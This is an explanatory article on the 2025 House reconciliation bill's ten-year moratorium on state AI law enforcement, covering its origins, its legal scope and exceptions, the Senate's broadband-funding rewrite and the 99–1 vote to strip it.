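# The House Energy and Commerce Committee's 2025 ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws

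## Where did the moratorium come from, and how did it pass the House?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill, H.R. 1, which its Republican sponsors named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. One clause, Section 43201(c), would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating artificial intelligence (AI). This clause, the House moratorium, never took effect. The Senate rewrote it in June and voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it.

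Congress had passed no general statute on AI, and states had begun writing their own. Colorado went furthest, with an act in May 2024 that required risk assessments and transparency for AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* cites the act as an example of states moving first. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it, but his signing statement warned of "a complex compliance regime" for AI companies and asked Congress for a federal law that would override state laws like it.

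Congress can override, or preempt, state law wherever the Constitution gives it power to act. It usually relies on its power over commerce between the states, and much AI software is sold across state lines. A preemptive statute ordinarily replaces state rules with a national one. The House moratorium would have blocked state enforcement but set no national rule. This made a moratorium look like a fallback for a Congress with no rules of its own to offer, according to Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's *Policy analysis* for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

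### The "learning period"

The idea came from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for free markets and limited government. On 29 May 2024, twelve days after Polis signed the Colorado act, he published an essay calling for a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation. A week later he proposed it in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Thierer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, gave two reasons for it. It would give new products breathing space, which mattered most to small firms and open-source developers, and it would give legislators time to find out which problems needed rules at all. He modeled it partly on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which restrained state taxes on internet access and online commerce.

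Thierer's 2024 proposal was in some ways milder than the moratorium the House passed, and in one way broader. He wanted to hold back new federal and state mandates, including any new AI agency or licensing scheme, while the House moratorium bound only states and localities. He expected existing law to go on applying, but the House version also covered AI laws already on the books. He also thought states would have to keep some of their traditional authority, in areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement. He didn't say how many years the pause should last, while the House set a term of ten years.

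By spring 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, had asked for comments on a federal privacy law and included a question about state AI legislation. Thierer (2025) responded on 3 April with *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He wrote that full preemption would be best, but that deciding its scope was legally hard and politically contentious, and he doubted that Congress could agree on what a federal framework should contain. He saw a moratorium as a way around this disagreement. He wanted it at least to block state regulation of the most powerful models, such as a California bill vetoed in 2024, and suggested extending it to algorithmic discrimination laws like Colorado's.

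Five weeks later, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, used the phrase at a hearing on competition with China in AI. At the end of the hearing, held on 8 May 2025, he asked four executives whether they would support "a 10 year learning period" on comprehensive state regulation "or some form of federal preemption" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). The "or" let them agree without saying which option they supported. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he was "not sure what a 10 year learning period means" but that one federal approach with a light touch "sounds great to me". Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD said she would appreciate an aligned federal approach with thoughtful regulation, and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave agreed with both.

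Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, came closest to endorsing a pause. He liked the idea of giving the country time, but added that many details remained to be worked out and that the federal government should lead on product safety and pre-release reviews. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the others agreed with Altman. They did agree on having a single federal approach, but none of the four plainly said yes to ten years without state rules.

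Guthrie released his text three days after the hearing, on Sunday 11 May. Zweifel-Keegan took the timing to mean that Cruz's seemingly offhand question had been part of a plan between the two chambers. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reports that Cruz, asked on 14 May about coordination with House Republicans, said only that discussions were under way. Guthrie told the same reporters that the language came from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House task force on AI that Obernolte had co-chaired. Thierer can therefore claim the concept and its name but not, on Guthrie's account, the drafting. Obernolte had his own reasons; in February he had called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue" and fifty sets of state rules an enormous barrier to entry.

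### A ban inside a budget bill

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, which in 2025 meant Republicans needed some Democratic votes, but a budget reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by simple majority. In reconciliation, Congress instructs its committees to meet budget targets by changing the laws they oversee, then combines their changes into one bill. The target for Energy and Commerce was a reduction of $880 billion over ten years.

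In return, the Senate limits what such a bill may contain. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to another purpose. The provision is then removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, advises whether a provision complies. Simply ordering states to stop enforcing their AI laws neither spends nor raises money, so a provision that did only that would have been easy to challenge.

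This explains why the moratorium appears in a spending provision. Section 43201 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) first appropriates $500 million to the Department of Commerce for replacing old business systems with commercial AI, adopting AI models that make its services more efficient, and cybersecurity. The moratorium follows as subsection (c). The money would have stayed available until 30 September 2035, and a ten-year ban enacted in the summer of 2025 would have expired within months of that date.

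According to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), an unsigned summary of the debate, Obernolte told the committee that the provision's primary purpose was to fund the use of AI in government operations, and that the moratorium would keep a tangle of separate state rules from burdening that work. IAPP, citing Politico, quoted Guthrie making a similar argument, that the committee was adding "guardrails" against state laws "to protect the integrity of this project". Zweifel-Keegan added the missing step, which is that if divergent state laws slow the spread of commercial AI, the government has less to buy and modernizes less efficiently. He expected critics to find this contrived.

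They had good grounds, because nothing in the section made the spending depend on the ban. The department could have bought its systems under subsections (a) and (b) without (c). The ban was also out of proportion to the spending, since it covered every state's AI laws and the money was for one department's computers. Obernolte himself went beyond the budgetary case. S&P Global reported him telling the same session that without the moratorium "the people we are hurting the worst are the entrepreneurs", an argument about the AI market that has little to do with the Commerce Department's software.

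Opinion was split on whether the clause would survive. The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures wrote to the committee on 13 May that the clause violated the Byrd rule. Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, told an IAPP conference that week that the clause was "very well written" and had a decent chance of becoming law.

### The committee's votes

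The committee took up its text at 2 p.m. on Tuesday 13 May and adjourned at 4:17 p.m. the next day. It worked through four subtitles in turn: energy, environment, communications and health. The moratorium was in the communications subtitle, which mainly dealt with the auction of radio spectrum for wireless broadband, worth an estimated $88 billion.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, offered an amendment to strike the moratorium, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". Doris Matsui of California pointed to state laws against harms that federal law did not clearly protect against. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York said that the bipartisan task force had worked for two years on proposals, none of which Congress had enacted, and predicted that a moratorium would guarantee further inaction. Scott Peters, another California Democrat, backed Pallone's amendment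 because he thought ten years was too long, though he said preemption might be appropriate for AI. The unsigned summary records only two Republicans speaking against the amendment, Obernolte and Laurel Lee of Florida.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29–24 to send the whole communications subtitle, including spectrum auctions, to the Budget Committee, according to its official record, *Full Committee Markup* (2025), and Axios (2025). IAPP reported this tally, the one most often cited for the session, as a vote to advance the moratorium. The vote on the moratorium itself was on Pallone's amendment to remove it, which failed 24–29. The energy and environment subtitles also advanced 29–24, so the tally reflects party discipline more than members' opinions of AI regulation. Still, every Republican who voted on Pallone's amendment had a chance to remove the moratorium, and the amendment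 got no more votes than Democrats gave most of the others that day.

The moratorium's defenders gave the most ground on its length. "No one wants this to go on for ten years," Obernolte told the committee, as Hendrix reported. He said Congress needed to "get its act together" and pass a framework, and that the moratorium would last only until it did. But the text set a ten-year period from the date of enactment, with no trigger to end it sooner, so a later Congress would have had to pass a law to shorten it. Obernolte expected Congress to act, while Ocasio-Cortez expected it not to, citing the task force's own unused proposals. A spokesman for Polis, whom Obernolte cited as a supporter, said Polis would prefer a term of two to four years.

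### To the floor

The Budget Committee, which had to combine the various committees' work into one bill, voted the package down on 16 May. The vote was on the bill as a whole, so it was not a rejection of the AI clause in particular. Republican leaders brought the package to the House floor within a week.

The moratorium changed slightly on its way through the House. IAPP reported that the revised clause covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems that had "entered into interstate commerce", but spared state laws carrying criminal penalties. The commerce wording fits the constitutional argument Obernolte had been making since February. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium from the bill in the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the full House may consider. She failed, so the House never voted on the clause by itself.

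On 21 May, a week after the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban and a day before the floor vote, one of its subcommittees held a hearing, documented in the committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2025). Thierer was among the witnesses. The R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* quotes him telling members that a moratorium would grant innovators "some breathing space", nearly the same words he had used in his essay a year earlier.

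The House passed H.R. 1 on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium got little attention in the floor debate for such a far-reaching measure, according to *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025), a RealClearMarkets opinion piece, though Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, did bring it up. Within three weeks Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, posted on X that she would have voted against it had she known it contained the moratorium. The piece names no other member who said this.

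Her statement is believable, since the clause took up a page or two of a very long bill about taxes and spending, but it does not show that anyone hid the clause. Guthrie had published the text eleven days before the vote, his committee had debated it and held a roll-call vote, and state legislators had publicly organized against it. Republicans on Energy and Commerce could hardly have claimed not to know about it. Her remark matters because the bill would have failed, 214 to 215, if one Republican had switched sides and everyone else had voted the same way. If she had objected in time, party leaders would presumably have bargained with her before risking that, and the moratorium would have been an easy concession.

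## What would it have stopped states from doing?

Section 43201(c) of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, as the House passed it, would have barred any state or "political subdivision" from enforcing its own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce", subject to a list of exceptions. Supporters and opponents both expected this to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI act. They disagreed about what else it would block, and some opponents thought a state would lose the power to sue a company whose software cheated its customers.

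Two of the most detailed reviews of the affected laws came from opponents of the moratorium. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) sets out the view of Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Haykel (2025) wrote *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Haykel granted that preemption could in principle help small firms, and rated the moratorium "likely" to void six of 16 state laws, with eight rated "possible" and two "unlikely".

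### The ban itself

The moratorium would also have blocked enforcement of local rules. Cantwell's list includes San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis, which had all banned the use of algorithms to set rents. Federal agencies could have carried on as before, and state attorneys general could still have sued under federal statutes that allow them to, because the moratorium covered only state and local laws.

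States could still have passed AI laws, but Cantwell thought few legislatures would bother if they could not enforce them. The House version ended the Commerce Department's AI funding on 30 September 2034, a year earlier than the committee's text. A ten-year ban enacted in the summer of 2025 would therefore have lasted most of a year longer than the spending that was supposed to justify it.

The text did not define "regulating", and much of the dispute was over its meaning. David Brody, a civil rights and technology lawyer, gave it the widest reading in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (2025). He argued that any law regulates a system as soon as someone applies the law to it, so a fraud statute written decades before AI would count. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, defended a narrower reading. They were sure only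 that the ban covered laws placing standards, liability, taxes or fees specifically on AI. If the word proved ambiguous, they expected courts to rely on the presumption against preemption, a rule of interpretation under which Congress displaces the states' traditional powers only when it clearly means to. They conceded that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law.

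The reference to interstate commerce would not have narrowed the ban much because, as Brody pointed out, the Supreme Court reads interstate commerce broadly. The phrase might have mattered for a tool that a state built and used itself.

### How wide is an "automated decision system"?

The section took its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. An "AI system" was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. The definition of an automated decision system also covered processes based on statistical modeling or "data analytics" rather than AI. The process had to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, that had to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

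A credit score calculated with a decades-old statistical formula fits this definition. So does a program that ranks job applicants by test results, though few people would call either one AI. Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) argued that the definition also covers nearly every content moderation system, which would bring in many state internet laws. Brody's conclusion that the term meant "any meaningful use of a computer" is too strong, because it requires treating almost all computing as data analytics and almost every output as simplified. A video call, for example, gives nobody a score or a recommendation. But even a moderate reading covers much of the ordinary software used in lending, insurance, hiring and social media. Haykel rated New York's limits on addictive feeds for children as "possible" but noted that such laws did not appear to be the intended target.

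Cantwell counted 17 states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of profiling, which usually means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things like a person's finances, health or behavior. Zweifel-Keegan expected the moratorium to suspend such rules on automated decisions but leave the rest of each privacy law in force, if courts could separate the two. Frazier and Thierer also thought general privacy laws would survive, though rules that applied only to AI might not.

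### The exceptions, and the word "and"

The first exception covered state laws that met three conditions. First, a law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, help its deployment, or streamline procedures such as permitting and procurement to speed its adoption. Second, the law could not place any substantive requirement, including civil liability, on the covered systems unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated non-AI systems with "comparable functions" the same way. Third, any fees or bonds had to be reasonable, based on cost, and equal for comparable systems.

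Suppose a state has a general ban on deceptive business practices, and a company's chatbot misleads customers about refunds. The ban meets the equal-treatment condition, because a scripted phone menu that gave the same false information would also break the law. It also meets the fee condition, because it charges no fee. But its purpose is to protect buyers, and it does nothing to promote AI. The text put "and" before the fee condition, so read literally, it exempted only laws that met all three conditions, and this ban would not qualify. Brody made this argument five days after the House vote. He added that changing "and" to "or" would not fix the problem, because a law could then qualify merely by charging no unfair fee. With that change, even Colorado's act would have been exempt.

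The drafters probably meant to spare two groups of laws, those that promote AI and those that treat it like other technology, with the fee condition applying to both. The literal reading gives the words about generally applicable laws almost no effect, since hardly any general law exists mainly to promote AI, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, noted that a later Senate draft rearranged the list, likely to make the fee condition apply to each group. One point in favor of the literal reading is that the House had already reworked the committee's list once, adding "or" between the two kinds of law that promote AI but leaving in place the "and" that causes the problem.

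Supporters instead argued that a general law needs no exception because it does not regulate AI in the first place. Frazier and Thierer described the ban as covering laws that specifically target AI. Representative Obernolte told the House hearing on 21 May that if consumer protection laws do not single out AI, "the states will be free to do that", as IAPP reported. The text did not limit the ban to laws that single out AI, though that is a natural reading of its purpose. Its equal-treatment condition also referred to requirements on AI "imposed under a generally applicable law", which suggests that the drafters thought general laws could regulate AI.

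Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, a law firm's note on the attorneys general who opposed the clause, also interpreted it as sparing neutral laws, including deceptive-practices statutes. A court would probably have agreed, but a state might have had to win a lawsuit to confirm this. In The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the industry, similarly thought it was reasonable to read the exceptions as sparing privacy laws but risky to count on courts to do so.

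The test of "comparable functions" compared AI only with other "models and systems", so a rule that held a diagnostic program to the same standard as a human doctor might have failed it. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned opponents' paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argued that often no comparable technology exists because AI usually takes over work from a person. The paper went too far in concluding that the exception saved no state laws and that self-driving cars could ignore speed limits, because many general laws apply to AI and older technology alike.

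Frazier and Thierer had the same difficulty when they advised states on how to write a law the moratorium wouldn't block. They suggested that a state could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems used in lending, instead of banning AI-driven discrimination in lending. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name. A requirement written only for them would have had no non-covered system to compare them with, so the suggested law would probably have been unenforceable too.

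The exception for criminal penalties was easier to use because it followed an "or" and so applied on its own. It spared any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that this exception and the commerce wording, both late additions, followed talks with consumer protection groups and mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. The exception set no minimum severity for the penalty, so a state could apparently have kept an AI disclosure rule in force by making a violation a minor criminal offense. That would have given states a reason to use criminal law where a fine might be enough.

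### Four laws about AI and its products

**Colorado's AI Act** is the clearest example of a law the moratorium would have blocked. Its duties applied specifically to AI and included reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The state's attorney general was to enforce them with civil penalties. Haykel rated the act "likely" to be blocked, and Zweifel-Keegan cited it as the kind of law the moratorium seemed to target.

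The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires transparency and gives consumers rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. The House also used "materially influence" in its definition of an automated decision system, so the moratorium would have blocked the lighter law as well.

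**Montana's election deepfake law** would probably have become unenforceable too. It lets a candidate or party sue over an unlabeled deepfake distributed within 60 days of an election, and it lets the state's elections regulator impose civil penalties. Cantwell listed it among the election laws that states could no longer enforce because they carried no criminal penalty. The required label must state that AI significantly edited the material, so Montana would have struggled to call the law generally applicable. Its better argument would have been that the law regulates the video rather than the AI system that made it. Haykel took this distinction seriously for a similar Wisconsin law, rating preemption only "possible".

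**A criminal ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material** would have survived under the House version, even if it applied only to AI images. It would have been at risk under the committee's version, which had no criminal exception. Civil measures against related harms would have been at risk under both versions. Cantwell's list includes a California law that requires social media platforms to provide a way to report sexually explicit deepfakes and to take them down.

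**Tennessee's ELVIS Act** is the hardest of the four to classify. The act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, real or simulated, against unauthorized use. Cantwell thought the moratorium could preempt laws of this kind because they "specifically call out AI". That description fits the Illinois and Utah laws on her list, but Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, used the ELVIS Act as his example of a law that plainly responds to AI without mentioning it. The act bans voice imitation by any technology. He thought experts might well give four different answers on whether such a law is "generally applicable". Haykel rated the act "possible" and thought the outcome could depend on whether a court examined only the 2024 changes or all of Tennessee's older law on the use of people's names and likenesses.

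Neither Cantwell nor Haykel discussed the act's criminal penalty. The statutory text published by Right of Publicity Roadmap (2024) makes unauthorized use a Class A misdemeanor as well as grounds for a civil suit. Holland & Knight (2024) noted that both apply to people who distribute voice-cloning tools as well as to those who use a voice without permission. Tennessee's prosecutors could therefore have continued to bring charges. It is less certain that a singer could still have sued. The civil suit would have survived if "to the extent that" preserved every way of enforcing a rule whose breach is a crime. If the phrase preserved only the criminal penalty, the singer would have had to argue that the act is generally applicable.

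### State agencies and private lawsuits

Many states have rules for their own use of AI, and the two opponents' reviews conflict on whether the moratorium would have blocked them. New Hampshire forbids its agencies to use AI for discriminatory classification or for warrantless real-time biometric surveillance in public places. Cantwell listed this law among those the moratorium would block. She thought states could still enforce rules on AI they developed themselves, but not on commercial AI they bought. Haykel rated the law "unlikely" to be blocked, because he saw no connection between an agency's own conduct and interstate commerce. He was less confident about Maine's restrictions on facial recognition, which also forbid agreements with outside suppliers.

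Cantwell has the stronger argument about commerce, since a product bought from an out-of-state vendor has surely entered it. The exceptions also support her, because they spared laws that streamline procurement to speed the adoption of AI, which would have been unnecessary if the ban had never applied to procurement. But the ban was on enforcing laws, and an agency that declines to buy a product enforces nothing against anyone. A state would have had a weaker case if it sued to make a city's police department obey limits on facial recognition.

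It was also unclear whether the ban on enforcement covered private lawsuits. When a Montana candidate sues over a deepfake, the state is not a party, though its court applies its law. Brody argued that this counts as state enforcement and cited *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a private libel suit because a state court was applying state law. The comparison is imperfect because *Sullivan* concerned constitutional limits on state power, not what Congress means when it forbids a state to "enforce" a law. Better evidence for Brody's reading is that the moratorium listed civil liability among the requirements that could disqualify a law from its exceptions, and private suits commonly impose civil liability. If a court had rejected that reading, candidates could still have sued under Montana's law even though the state's regulator would have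 lost its power to fine.

In a joint letter, 40 state attorneys general from both parties criticized the lack of any federal standard to replace the blocked laws. Frazier and Thierer replied that existing federal law would still apply, as would state laws on deception, discrimination and defective products. As precedents they cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act and a 1996 telecommunications law, neither of which fully replaced the state rules it displaced. Their reply does not cover AI-specific duties, such as Colorado's impact assessments, which would have had no federal substitute. For everything else, it depends on general state laws remaining enforceable, but the exception the drafters relied on to preserve those laws did not protect them when read literally.

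## How did the Senate rewrite it, and why did it vote 99–1 to remove it?

In the Senate, the House moratorium had to comply with the Byrd rule because Republicans, with 53 seats, could not waive it on their own. Bobby Kogan, a budget specialist at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, thought a standalone moratorium would "almost certainly" break the rule. The terms of a federal grant had a better chance of complying, because they help determine who gets the money. Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee therefore made the ban a grant condition in text he released on 5 June 2025.

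Cruz attached the condition to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which provides states with $42.45 billion for internet access. His version added $500 million to BEAD, let states spend grants on AI infrastructure as well as broadband, and withheld new BEAD money from any state that enforced its AI laws during the next ten years. TCAI, an advocacy group, posted the full text in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025).

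Even some supporters of a pause disliked tying it to broadband. *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium*, a statement from the International Center for Law & Economics, called the link a bad precedent, though perhaps the least harmful option "given procedural constraints".

The first draft was only partly a grant condition. Subsection (p) withheld money from states that did not comply, but subsection (q) provided that no state "may enforce" its AI laws for ten years, whether or not it took any money. The Center for American Progress pointed out that this was still a standalone ban much like the House's. On 25 June, Cruz published a revised draft that bound only states that accepted new money. It also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" but kept the ten-year term.

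### The parliamentarian rules twice

The parliamentarian first approved the Senate pause on 21 June, according to CFO Dive. Her approval meant the pause could stay in the bill with a simple majority. Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reported that changes to Cruz's text had been crucial to winning her approval. Kogan had expected even a BEAD condition to fail, because he thought a state's AI laws were incidental to broadband funding.

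Within days the parliamentarian reopened the review. Cantwell told reporters on Thursday 26 June that "last night they said they had to re-write it", and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the pause, called the new review "unusual but wonderful". According to a source quoted in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, the problem was that the text did not make clear whether the condition applied to the new $500 million or to all of BEAD.

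On Friday 27 June the Senate parliamentarian approved the pause again. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* reported that Senate Democrats had announced it complied "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million". Cruz left out that limit in his announcement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, and said "The issue is settled." The two parties kept arguing about the money for another three days.

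### Was $500 million at stake, or $42.45 billion?

Cruz described the pause as a condition of an "optional" $500 million program, but Cantwell said it endangered every state's existing broadband grant. The Commerce Department had already obligated, or legally committed, the $42.45 billion in grants to the states, but the states still needed federal approval to spend it on building networks.

One of Cantwell's two main arguments in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* concerned subsection (p) of the revised text, which referred to money under "this section". She took that phrase to mean the whole BEAD statute. States had not yet committed their grants to the companies that would lay the cables, and she argued that doing so would trigger the condition. Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, also criticized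 the pause, but they took subsection (p) to cover only money that the department obligated after the bill became law.

Her other argument was stronger, and Arnold and Bullock shared it. The bill let the department "deobligate", or take back, "grant funds awarded to" a state that was breaking the pause. That wording did not limit the department to taking back the new money. A state that accepted any part of the $500 million and later enforced a forbidden law, even by mistake, could therefore have lost its entire BEAD grant. Arnold and Bullock called this reading clear and unambiguous in their published commentary, though they acknowledged in a memo of 26 June that a court might disagree. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, repeated their analysis, so the worry was not confined to Democrats.

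Cantwell used the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. If the department had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the original BEAD money, Utah would have received less than $4 million, and taking it would have put the $317 million at risk.

By 30 June the two sides disagreed less than their statements suggested. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported Cruz's office as saying that a state could lose existing BEAD money only if it took the extra money. His office thereby conceded that the penalty could extend beyond the $500 million. This matches the compromise that Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reached the day before. Under that text the department could take back funds from a state only "if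 obligated any funds" from the new appropriation, but it was not limited to taking back those funds. The text probably did not meet the parliamentarian's terms as Democrats reported them.

The remaining dispute was whether a state could safely refuse the new money. Cantwell argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could reject a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new money. She also thought he could take back old money for another reason, such as poor performance, and award it again with the AI condition attached. Arnold and Bullock also considered this second route possible. Both routes depended on how aggressively Lutnick used his powers, so Cantwell overstated her case by treating the loss of all $42.45 billion as automatic under the bill. But the compromise text gave states no explicit right to refuse, even though Cruz kept calling the program optional.

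His position created a problem for his own side. If refusal really was safe, a state with many AI laws could give up a small grant and keep enforcing them, and companies would still face the mix of state rules that the pause was supposed to prevent. The condition would have been most effective where states stood to lose the most money, but threatening such a loss was hard to reconcile with the parliamentarian's ruling.

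### Could companies have enforced the pause themselves?

Arnold and Bullock also argued that AI companies could probably have enforced the pause in court. Subsection (q) provided that no covered state "may enforce" a law regulating AI. It did not mention the Commerce Department or make the loss of grant money the only remedy.

Arnold and Bullock compared the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from enforcing laws on airline prices, routes and services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), airlines sued to stop Texas from applying its rules on fare advertising, and the Supreme Court held that the act preempted them. Arnold and Bullock inferred from such cases that a ban worded this way lets a private company seek a court order against the state.

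*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. A company that expected a state to sue it could first ask a federal court to declare the state's law unenforceable. Or it could wait for the state to sue and raise the pause as a defense. In either case, the state could lose the ability to enforce its law even if the Commerce Department did nothing.

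The two texts are worded similarly, but the comparison is weakened by the fact that the airline act binds every state directly, while the revised pause would have bound only states that took a grant. The usual penalty for breaking a grant's terms is losing the grant, so a court might have refused to let companies sue over a bargain between a state and the federal government. A court would have found it harder to bar a company from raising the pause as a defense, because the company would only have been asking the court not to apply a law that the state had agreed not to enforce.

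If Arnold and Bullock were right, a state that regretted taking the money could not have paid it back and resumed enforcement, so the condition would have become a ban for the rest of the term. They saw this as a second Byrd rule problem, because giving rights to companies outside the grant is not a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. They thought the parliamentarian had not ruled on the question, and proposed that the only penalty be to withdraw or deny the new money. The compromise text did not do this, and the Joint Center, a think tank focused on Black communities, criticized it for leaving states open to such lawsuits.

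### The Blackburn–Cruz text

Blackburn had opposed the pause largely because of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice against unauthorized imitation. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a new version, the Blackburn–Cruz text, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full. It cut the pause from ten years to five and named kinds of "generally applicable" law that states could keep enforcing:

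- laws on unfair or deceptive practices
- child online safety laws
- laws on child sexual abuse material
- rights of publicity, and protections for a person's name, image, voice or likeness
- common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case

The text also fixed the problematic "and" in the House moratorium, so a general consumer protection law no longer had to promote AI to be exempt. But neither Cruz's first draft nor the Blackburn–Cruz text kept the House's exception for laws with criminal penalties, so prosecutions under the ELVIS Act, like civil suits, now depended on the new list.

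The laws on the list also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", in order to "reasonably effectuate" their broader purposes. The ELVIS Act plainly protects people's voices, so it belongs on the list, but it is much less certain that it would have passed the burden test.

Arnold and Bullock thought the ELVIS Act would probably fail the proviso's test. They noted that a comma separates the proviso from the last item, common law, which suggests that the test applied to the whole list. Applying the test to common law alone would also make little sense, since rules that general are unlikely to burden AI disproportionately. They thought the cost of complying with the ELVIS Act would fall almost entirely on AI companies. On this view, the exemption Blackburn had negotiated did not cover the law she most wanted to save.

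Their point about the comma is persuasive, but "disproportionate" is ambiguous. If a court compared the burden on AI with the burden on other technology, the ELVIS Act would be at risk, because AI is now the main way to imitate a voice at scale. If it compared the burden with the law's purpose, Tennessee could argue that banning unauthorized voice cloning is a proportionate way to protect singers. The reference to a law's "broader underlying purposes" supports the second reading. So does the list, because Congress would have had little reason to name voice protections if they usually failed the test. Tennessee might well have won, but probably only after a lawsuit.

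Cantwell argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that the test would affect a much wider group of cases. She expected social media companies to use it against lawsuits over addictive feeds, because recommendation algorithms are automated decision systems. She also said that states and parents would have to prove that their laws did not overburden the companies. The amendment did not specify who had to prove this, but it gave companies a new argument, and even a weak argument could have delayed the lawsuits.

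The R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer works, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that the pause had never applied to generally applicable laws, so the list only made this explicit. It accused opponents of exaggerating the loopholes and predicted that states would instead stretch the exemption to regulate AI under another name. This could well have happened, but it does not answer Arnold and Bullock's reading of the proviso. R Street offered no alternative reading of "undue or disproportionate burden", and it acknowledged that many questions about enforcement remained.

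### The deal collapses

The agreement lasted less than a day. Child safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans objected to it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*. On the evening of Monday 30 June, during a marathon of Senate votes on amendments to H.R. 1, Blackburn withdrew her support. She called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", Axios reported, and said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections for children and online privacy.

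Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the pause. Blackburn then offered another with Cantwell. Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, cosponsored it, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). The new amendment struck the entire section, including the $500 million.

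Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" and that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed its failure on outside interests, including China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and the head of a teachers' union. Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the many Republican state officials who had opposed the pause.

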